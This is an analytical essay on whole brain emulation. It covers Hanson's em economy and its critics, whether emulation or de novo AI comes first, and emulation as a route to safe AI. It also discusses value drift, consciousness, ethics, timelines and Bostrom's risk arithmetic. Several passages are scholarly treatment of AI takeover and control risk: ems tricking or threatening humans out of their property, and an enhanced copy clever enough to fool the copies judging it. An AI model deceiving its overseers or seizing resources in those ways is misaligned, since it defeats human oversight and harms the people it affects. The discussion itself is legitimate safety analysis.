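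Ems typically run at 1,000 times human speed. Most work in virtual offices, and those that need a physical body have one about a millimetre tall, so that it can keep up with their thoughts. They crowd into a few dense cities because, at that speed, signals between distant cities seem slow and an hour's flight would feel like about forty days. After about a century of work, as the em experiences it, an em becomes too inflexible to compete and retires to a slower speed, which costs much less.

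Humans live outside these cities. They all have to retire, and those who own part of the em economy become very rich. Hanson writes that the rest are "likely to starve", as Baum (2017) points out in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, a review for the journal *Futures*. The era lasts a year or two for humans, but one or two thousand years for a typical em. Hanson doesn't try to predict what comes next.

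Some of this follows from ordinary economics. If companies can copy workers freely and the copies can replace people in nearly every job, wages will fall and humans will lose their jobs. But whether companies can copy workers freely depends on politics. Hanson accepts that strong global regulation could keep wages up, but doubts that governments could manage the surveillance it would need.

Much of the rest is judgement. Hanson infers from studies of productive people today that ems will tend to be married, religious and early risers. He gives them twelve-hour working days. He also has them adopt prediction markets, which turn people's bets on outcomes into forecasts and which he has promoted for years. Baum suspects that Hanson built his hopes for today's society into the scenario. Hanson expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of the futures that meet his assumptions, and in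 10% of all futures.

### What an hour of em labour would cost

An em cannot earn less than its hardware costs for long, so ems can replace people only when that hardware costs less than a human wage. At today's prices, it costs far more. A 2026 estimate says an em would need about 20,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, mainly because the chips have to hold the state of every synapse in memory. Schons's figure of 1 to 3 petabytes implies a similar number, since it would fill 12,500 to 37,500 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

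At $2 per chip per hour, one em would cost $40,000 an hour. It might run at up to five times human speed, so each hour of human-equivalent work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a skilled worker.

Costs would therefore have to fall 40- to 200-fold to match a skilled professional, and 400- to 2,000-fold to match a worker who costs $20 an hour. If computing continued to get ten times cheaper every 6.4 years, as on the roadmap's commodity trend, the smaller reduction would take 10 to 15 years and the larger one 17 to 21. Memory may get cheaper more slowly. Even optimists don't expect a human emulation before the late 2040s, so the hardware could be affordable by the time one is ready to run.

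Speed is a more serious problem for Hanson's scenario. A detailed emulation updates its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At 1,000 times human speed, the computer would have a tenth of a microsecond for each update, enough time for light to travel only 30 metres. Twenty thousand chips could not exchange signals that quickly. Hanson assumes specialised hardware whose cost rises in proportion to speed, up to about a million times human speed. Without such hardware, ems could still work for low pay, but they could not go through a thousand years of history in one human year.

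### Docile ems and edited minds

In a 2016 review for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that Hanson's method undermines itself. Hanson predicts what ems will do from what humans do, yet he also says that companies will copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group of people. Caplan thinks they would choose humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, which would make most of the book's social detail wrong. Hanson had raised this possibility in 2008, writing that the robot world might consist mainly of trillions of copies of a few very docile minds.

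Scott Alexander took the point further in *Book Review* (2016), on his earlier blog Slate Star Codex. Employers could edit the workers they had instead of having to find perfect ones. They could give an em the equivalent of a permanent stimulant with no bodily side effects, or control the reward centres of its brain. Alexander feared this would end in an economy that kept growing with nobody left who enjoyed anything.

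Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that such workers would be less productive, because breaks improve even motivated people's work, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love and friendship help people form useful alliances. He made no promises about the long term, and claimed less expertise on how good an em society would be than on what would happen in it.

This is a reasonable answer for the first ems, whose brains nobody would understand well enough to redesign, but it is weaker for later ones. As Alexander observed, researchers could test each change on thousands of identical copies and restore any that went wrong. They would have a thousand subjective years or more to do this in Hanson's era, and it is hard to believe that they would still know only a few small "tweaks" by the end.

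Caplan also asked why owners wouldn't enslave ems and threaten them with pain. Hanson answered that low wages leave little profit in owning slaves, and that threats seem to work only for routine physical labour. In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan responded that this evidence comes from workers who were free to quit. He pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly even though they couldn't quit. He added that owners would know exactly how much to expect from each copy, which would make threats more effective.

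### Growth and human property

Caplan called monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim". He wrote that zoning alone might prevent it, as might shortages of land and raw materials. Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that countries would have a strong motive to remove obstacles if doing so let them dominate the world. This did not persuade Caplan, who argued that an economy doubling every month would have to overcome new bottlenecks ever faster. He put the chance of that happening, even if ems arrived, at one in a million or less.

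Later work by growth economists supports Hanson's view that growth would speed up. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a 2023 review revised in 2025, Trammell and Korinek concluded that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, even without automating research. They were less sure whether wages would rise or fall. This work does not support Hanson's figure of one month, which rests on two past transitions and some estimates about factories.

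Whether humans would keep their wealth is even less certain. Hanson hopes ems would respect human property, just as workers today don't rob pensioners, because everyone depends on the same laws and ems will want to retire too. Baum found this too optimistic. He wrote that if ems are so much more capable and so keen on profit, they could trick or threaten humans out of their property.

Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the risk would be about 40% per human year. This assumes roughly 100 generations a year. At Hanson's typical em speed, with 25 subjective years to a generation, there would be 40 generations a year and the risk would be about 18%, which is still alarming for an era that might last two years. Hanson replied only that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee.

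### Copies that act as one organism

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman suggested that ems might stop competing as individuals and instead form groups of related copies who would willingly let themselves be deleted for the good of the group. Such a group could save an em at its most alert and run a fresh copy for every short task. It could also try thousands of training methods, keep the copies that did best and delete the others. Selfish ems would resist this. Shulman argued that in a market where wages barely cover hardware, even a modest advantage would let the cooperative groups outbid everyone else.

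Loyalty would matter outside the workplace too. A group could staff an army or police force with copies of one trusted em and replace them before their opinions drifted. It might also accept a war that destroyed 90% of its members, since it could soon replace them.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that contracts and property rights would provide most of the same gains. For example, an em could agree, before being copied, that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He also argued that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups, because members who do different jobs learn different things and nobody knows how to merge their minds again. He noted that organisations and species tend to enforce loyalty strongly only on a small scale.

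The two accounts are more alike than they sound. In Hanson's account, spurs accept deletion, and clans share finances and legal liability. The accounts differ on how large such groups would become. Hanson's point about specialisation is a good reason to expect limits on group size in business, but it applies less to an army or a police force, where identical members are an advantage.

### Ems or AI first

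In 2008 Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote a series of blog posts, which became known as the AI-Foom debate, about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky expected somebody to design an AI that could improve itself, and thought it might quickly become far more intelligent than everyone else. Hanson considered emulation the most likely route to AI. In his post "Emulations Go Foom" he used emulation as his example of a sudden change, and he doubted that any single project would take over the world.

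Hanson's confidence that *de novo* AI was far off came largely from an informal survey. He asked researchers with at least twenty years in AI how far their own fields had come in that time. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he reported that they typically answered 5 to 10% of the way to human ability, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

Alexander thought Hanson had applied a double standard. Hanson set aside published surveys in which AI researchers gave much earlier dates, but accepted a few enthusiasts' estimate that emulation might take about a century, without surveying neuroscientists. Alexander also pointed out that engineers usually build a technology before they can copy the biological version; for example, the Wright brothers' first plane did not flap its wings.

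Progress in AI has undercut the assumption in *The Age of Em* that other AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. As of December 2026, AI systems trained from scratch write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, while nobody has emulated even a mouse brain. AI also needs far fewer chips. If a copy of a leading model runs on 8 to 16 chips, the 20,000 chips needed for one em could run at least 1,250 copies.

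Yudkowsky was therefore right to take *de novo* AI more seriously. But so far no single project has pulled far ahead of the others. Several large companies have leading models and often overtake one another, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

In 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI agents, Hanson restated his position in a post that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes. He still expected the next jump in growth "sometime in the next few centuries", after which the economy might double every few months. He named AI as the likely cause, and ems as only one form that AI might take.

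By Hanson's own account, there would be no age of em if AI arrived first. In 1994 he wrote that the upload era would end once human-level AI was available at a competitive hardware cost. His growth model depends less on which comes first, because the variable *U* can stand for AI systems as well as ems. His financial advice also depends less on the order, since a footnote to the 1994 essay recommends the same preparation, owning assets instead of relying on wages, in case AI comes before uploads.

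## Emulation as a way to make advanced AI safe

Hanson asked what would happen if emulations came first, and some people who worry about advanced AI have asked whether anyone should try to make that happen. Nobody knows how to be sure that a *de novo* AI has good values. A faithful copy of a decent person would already have that person's values, so nobody would need to define them or train them in.

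In the more ambitious version of the proposal, emulated people would be the first minds to go beyond human level. They would think faster than other people and improve their own intelligence in careful steps, eventually becoming a superintelligence that still cared about humans. In the more modest version, the emulations would stay roughly human. A project would make many copies of a few trusted researchers, and the copies would do years of AI safety research in months.

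In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Salamon and Shulman described emulation as "not a stable resting point" but something that might help in building safe AI. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, mentions that emulations could also do the jobs that companies want *de novo* AI for, which would make a ban on such AI easier to maintain. One of his readers added that an AI could study an emulation to learn what people value, even if the emulation ran too slowly to do any work.

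The case for emulation as a route to safe AI holds only if the copy keeps the original's values, making and running copies is acceptable, emulation arrives in time to matter, and trying to build it doesn't produce something worse first.

### Whether the copy keeps its values

The argument for the first premise is that a person's values depend on how their brain works, so a model that reproduces those workings will reproduce the values too. A project could also choose people to emulate whose conduct others have watched for decades, while AI developers have no such record for a new model.

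The most detailed criticism, the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* by LessWrong user djbinder, warns that small errors in the copy could leave a project with someone who is "effectively drunk or insane". People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, but small chemical changes can alter a personality. Common antidepressants change how people process emotions, and benzodiazepines impair memory formation. Changing one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects how people think. These effects come from the same molecular machinery that governs learning, and emulation is weakest at learning because nobody knows the update rules. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might pass for the original on its first day but become a different person over the following months.

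Tests would have to run long enough for the drift to appear, and there is no agreed standard for passing them. A researcher named Brown told MIT's McGovern Institute that there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means.

Shulman's idea of using a fresh copy for each short task would limit the drift, provided each copy got notes on the work so far. Whether this helps depends on how long a copy stays accurate. Copies that last 30 seconds could hardly tell good research from bad, while copies that last a month might be very useful. But a month of research is mostly learning, so a copy that stays accurate that long must already have nearly correct update rules.

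Machine learning could fill in the missing rules, but this weakens the argument for trusting the result. Engineers can adjust the unknown parts until the whole system reasons well, but those parts may still be quite different from the ones the person had. The system could behave like the original for half a minute and then learn from its experience in ways no human would.

Even a perfect copy of a person would wake up in circumstances no human has faced. It would have no biological body, might think faster than its friends and family, and could meet thousands of versions of itself. How the person behaved in an ordinary career is a poor guide to how the copy would behave in those circumstances.

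Self-enhancement makes this worse, because raising someone's intelligence far beyond the human range would change them much more than an antidepressant does. Testing changes on copies, as Alexander described, would be a real safeguard, especially if unmodified copies judged the results. It would be less reliable against a long series of small changes, or if the modified copy became clever enough to fool its judges. A reckless project could skip the judging and keep the most intelligent copies, even if their values had changed.

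Safety also depends on who controls the hardware the copies run on. An owner who controls it can restart any copy that objects to an order and stop running copies of people who object often, so the copies' good values protect nobody. If the copies control their own hardware, a few people hold enormous power, and history gives little reason to think ordinary human values are enough to restrain them.

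The memo adds that developers understand language models better than they would understand an emulation, and have tested them far more. This is less convincing, because nobody can yet confidently read a language model's values from its internals either, and people who knew the original person would have some idea of what to look for in the copy. The first premise is fairly strong for short runs of an accurate copy doing familiar work, but weak for emulations that enhance themselves.

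### Consciousness and survival

Whether it is acceptable to make and run copies depends partly on whether they have experiences. If they don't, deleting one harms nobody, but if they do, the project is running a workforce of people whom it can pause and erase. The safety argument doesn't depend on whether copies have experiences, because it concerns what they do.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that emulations would be conscious. Like Moravec, he imagined replacing someone's neurons one at a time. His replacements were chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared suddenly during the process, replacing a single neuron would end a full inner life. If it faded, someone with only faint experiences would sincerely insist that colours looked as bright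 as ever. Chalmers found it more plausible that consciousness would remain, in which case a computer model with the same organisation should have it too.

Massimo Pigliucci, another philosopher, replied that consciousness may depend on what brains are made of, and pointed out that a simulation of photosynthesis produces no sugar. According to the newsletter *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth similarly argues in a prize-winning 2025 essay that consciousness belongs to living systems and not to computation. In *AIs are not people*, Belrose (2026) argues that software cannot be conscious because anyone can copy, reset and repeat it, while a living thing changes irreversibly. Belrose is writing about AI, but an emulation is also software that anyone can copy and reset.

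The disagreement is over whether consciousness is more like sugar, which a simulation can't make, or more like a sum, which a simulated calculator can really compute. The gradual replacement argument doesn't settle this. It shows that Pigliucci's view implies people could be badly wrong about their own experience, which is strange but not contradictory.

An emulation could be conscious and still be a different person from the original. Suppose a scan leaves a woman unharmed, and her emulation wakes up in a computer with the same memories. She is still herself, and the two can have different conversations, so the emulation seems to be a new person. If so, it is hard to see how killing her during the scan would make the emulation her.

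Chalmers countered this with a case of gradual replacement, in which 1% of the brain is replaced each month. At no point does the person seem to die, so she seems to survive the whole process. The process could be sped up from 100 months to a day or a second, and there is no obvious speed at which she would stop surviving. Chalmers was willing to undergo gradual uploading but was less sure about the sudden kind. Derek Parfit's work suggests a third position, that identity matters less than people think. On this view, what matters is that someone carries on with the same memories and character, and two people could both do that.

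The scanning methods currently foreseen all cut up the brain, so a volunteer would not go through gradual replacement. Nicholas Agar has argued that uploading is therefore a bad bet, because someone with years left to live risks all of them on a disputed theory of mind. The safety proposal doesn't require the original person to survive, but it does require excellent researchers to volunteer, and Agar's argument gives the healthy ones a good reason to refuse.

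### The ethics of building them

Emulation would start with animals, and the moral status of an emulated animal is uncertain. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a principle of analogy, under which we assume that an emulated animal may have any mental property the original had and treat it accordingly. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes his example that pinching an emulated mouse's tail shows the same cruelty as pinching a real mouse's tail. Experimenters could, however, switch off an emulation's pain circuits without the side effects of a drug.

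The first human emulations would probably contain mistakes. Some might be in pain or confused, and unable to report it. Researchers would then have to choose between deleting a damaged person, storing them in the hope of repairing them later, and letting them run. "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses," said Sandberg, quoted in Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*.

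Successful copies would raise other problems. Gizmodo's report on Sandberg's work mentions the lack of privacy, illegal copying, instant erasure, unwanted editing and disputes over who owns a scan. It also raises the question of whether an emulation has a right to run in real time so it can take part in ordinary society.

These concerns conflict directly with the safety plan. Restarting a copy every month to prevent drift means erasing a month of someone's life each time. Giving copies a right to refuse erasure would remove the safeguard. Consent helps somewhat, because a project could recruit people who accept being restarted and could let each copy stop work when it wants to. But the original person gives that consent before the scan, and the copy, which only remembers giving it, might feel differently when its month is nearly over.

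### Whether it could arrive in time

Forecasts put human emulation decades away, and most forecasts of AGI are earlier. The remaining hope for using emulation to make advanced AI safe is that AGI could quickly finish developing it. The 2026 memo estimates how long that would take if AI did all the thinking and only the physical steps were slow.

| Stage after AGI | Time needed | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
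| Working out the update rules | 3–12 months | Laboratory-grown neurons take 1–3 months to mature for each round of experiments |
| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months | Each failure means another scan |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Fixing, expanding, staining and imaging the tissue |

The stages must happen mostly in order, since a test on mice means little without update rules. According to the memo, a very optimistic total is about six months, with around $10 billion of equipment and nearly everything working at the first attempt, but more than a year is more realistic. Scanning a human brain in one year would require about 16,000 microscopes, and scanning it in three months would require four times as many. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later found it had missed an important molecule could not rescan the same brain.

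A year is a long time if AI is improving quickly. The first emulation would compete with AI systems that had helped to build it, and it would cost far more to run than they would.

According to the memo, spending money now would hardly shorten the wait. If AGI is five years away, everything the field does before then would save about a month afterwards, because AI would redo most of the work better. An extra $100 million would save about 0.3 months.

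Emulation might still matter if governments stopped the development of more advanced AI and the ban held long enough. Suppose the ban has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, emulation takes *T* months and earlier spending saves Δ months. The spending makes a difference only if the ban would have collapsed during the months saved, which has a probability of about

*h*Δe^(−*hT*).

This is highest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it equals Δ/(e*T*). With Δ = 0.3 and *T* = 12, that is 0.9%. The memo also puts the chance that emulations are useful and such a ban exists at only 1%.

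Nearly all the inputs are guesses, and the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices. The weakest assumption is that AI close to AGI will be available to do the research. If a ban came before such AI existed, human scientists would have to do much more of the research, and the years of work beforehand would save much more than a month.

The memo drew few replies on LessWrong, where one reader agreed that emulation was a bad use of money for this purpose. The optimistic case is older. In 2023 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes ambitious technologies, held a workshop on whether emulation could come soon enough to help with AI safety. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, presented a plan there that he thought might produce human uploads before 2040 with unlimited funding. Sandberg, who helped organise the workshop, discussed the plan with Lisa Thiergart of the Machine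 Intelligence Research Institute in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*. One possible obstacle was barcoding, which gives each neuron its own molecular label so that software can follow it from slice to slice. Even if the whole plan worked, 2040 would be too late on many current forecasts of AGI.

### Bostrom's two transitions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom examined what would follow if emulation came first, beginning with three advantages that supporters claim. People would understand emulations better than AI, emulations would have human motives, and change would be slower because it would depend on faster hardware. He had doubts about each of them. Knowledge of ordinary people is a poor guide to emulations that run fast and can copy and edit themselves. Human motives don't guarantee that someone with great power will behave well. Slower change gives society more time to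 react, but it also gives more projects time to catch up, and their rivalry would create its own dangers.

His more original point was that emulation does not replace the transition to *de novo* AI. Sooner or later the emulations, or somebody else, would build it. The world would then have to survive two transitions instead of one. If *e* is the chance that the arrival of emulations ends in catastrophe, *a* the chance that AI does so when it comes first, and *a*′ the chance when it comes after emulations, then emulation first is safer only if

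*e* + (1 − *e*)*a*′ < *a*.

As an invented example, if AI alone carries a 20% risk and emulation a 10% risk, emulations would have to cut the later AI risk to about 11% to keep the total at 20%. Bostrom thought emulations probably would reduce the AI risk, since they could study the problem faster and with more experience of digital minds. He was unsure whether they would reduce it enough, and thought developing emulation first was attractive mainly to people who were very pessimistic about AI.

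Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) looked at how to lower the risk of the transition to brain emulation. They thought an earlier transition would be safer, because slow computers would make the change gradual. That advantage has shrunk as computers have improved, though the first emulations would still be slow and expensive. They also found that much depends on computer security. If thieves can easily steal copies of emulations or computing time, emulation could destabilise international politics. They favoured developing emulation openly, with free software, if computers can be kept secure, but openness might make things worse if they can't.

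### Partial results and neuromorphic AI

Bostrom's other objection is that partial progress toward emulation might teach scientists enough about the brain to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's mechanisms without copying any person. He considered this the worst of the three routes, because its builders would only partly understand the mechanisms they used and the result might not have a human's values. Funding emulation could therefore be a mistake even for someone who would prefer emulations to *de novo* AI.

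Partial success is also much more likely than complete success. An emulation has to reproduce learning, emotion and social instincts correctly all at once, while an AI company can use any one component that works. Someone with a good model of a mouse's cortex could enlarge it and train it on human tasks long before the emulation project had started on human brains. At least one company, Flourish, is looking for the brain's core algorithm, and it has $500 million in funding.

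Byrnes agrees that anyone who understands the brain well enough to emulate it could already build brain-like AGI. He thinks that, at best, a human connectome stored in advance might let emulation arrive at nearly the same time as brain-like AGI, and a very secretive project might then be the only one with emulations for a few years.

The worry about neuromorphic AI has changed since 2014. The leading AI systems are now *de novo*, and their builders have taken little from recent neuroscience. The 2026 memo lists 20 major advances in machine learning and finds that brain science strongly influenced only two, the idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks of 1989. It assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million of emulation research would be about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives 0.21% of a year, so the research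 would bring AGI forward by about a day. The memo's range is 0.2 to 4 days.

This estimate is an average, but Bostrom worried about an exceptional discovery. A project that found the cortex's learning rule would contribute far more than its share of the budget suggests, and the average doesn't show how bad that case would be. Still, if the estimate were ten times too low, the true figure would be only about eight days. As long as AI companies are making rapid progress by other means, emulation research adds little to the danger.

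A ban on advanced AI would reverse that. Emulation laboratories would be among the few places still discovering how to build intelligence, and their partial results would be the most useful resource for anyone who wanted to break the ban. Yet according to the memo, emulation is also most likely to help under such a ban. Anyone who included emulation in plans for a ban would have to restrict research on learning rules, even though emulations would be of little use without them.

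Byrnes proposes a way to get some of the safety benefit of emulation without building one. In his view, the cortex and a few other regions run general learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits behind innate drives, including social ones. He wants scientists to understand the drives before the learning algorithms, so that anyone who later builds brain-like AI will know how to make it care about people. Connectomes would help with this because they would show the circuits behind the drives in the hypothalamus, though they would reveal little about the cortex's learning rules.

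Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They point out that the cubic millimetres of cortex mapped so far leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. AI training today relies largely on people rating a model's answers. In Marblestone and Payne's view, this shapes the model's behaviour but seems to leave its internal drives unchanged.

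This goal is more modest and more realistic than emulation, since it doesn't require a working copy of anyone's brain. But as with the worm, a wiring map misses chemical signals, so Byrnes also wants data on the relevant molecules and follow-up experiments. In 2023 he thought it "not crazy to hope" for complete primate connectomes in the 2020s, but an engineer working on the fly connectome at Princeton replied that even a mouse connectome within a decade was somewhat optimistic.
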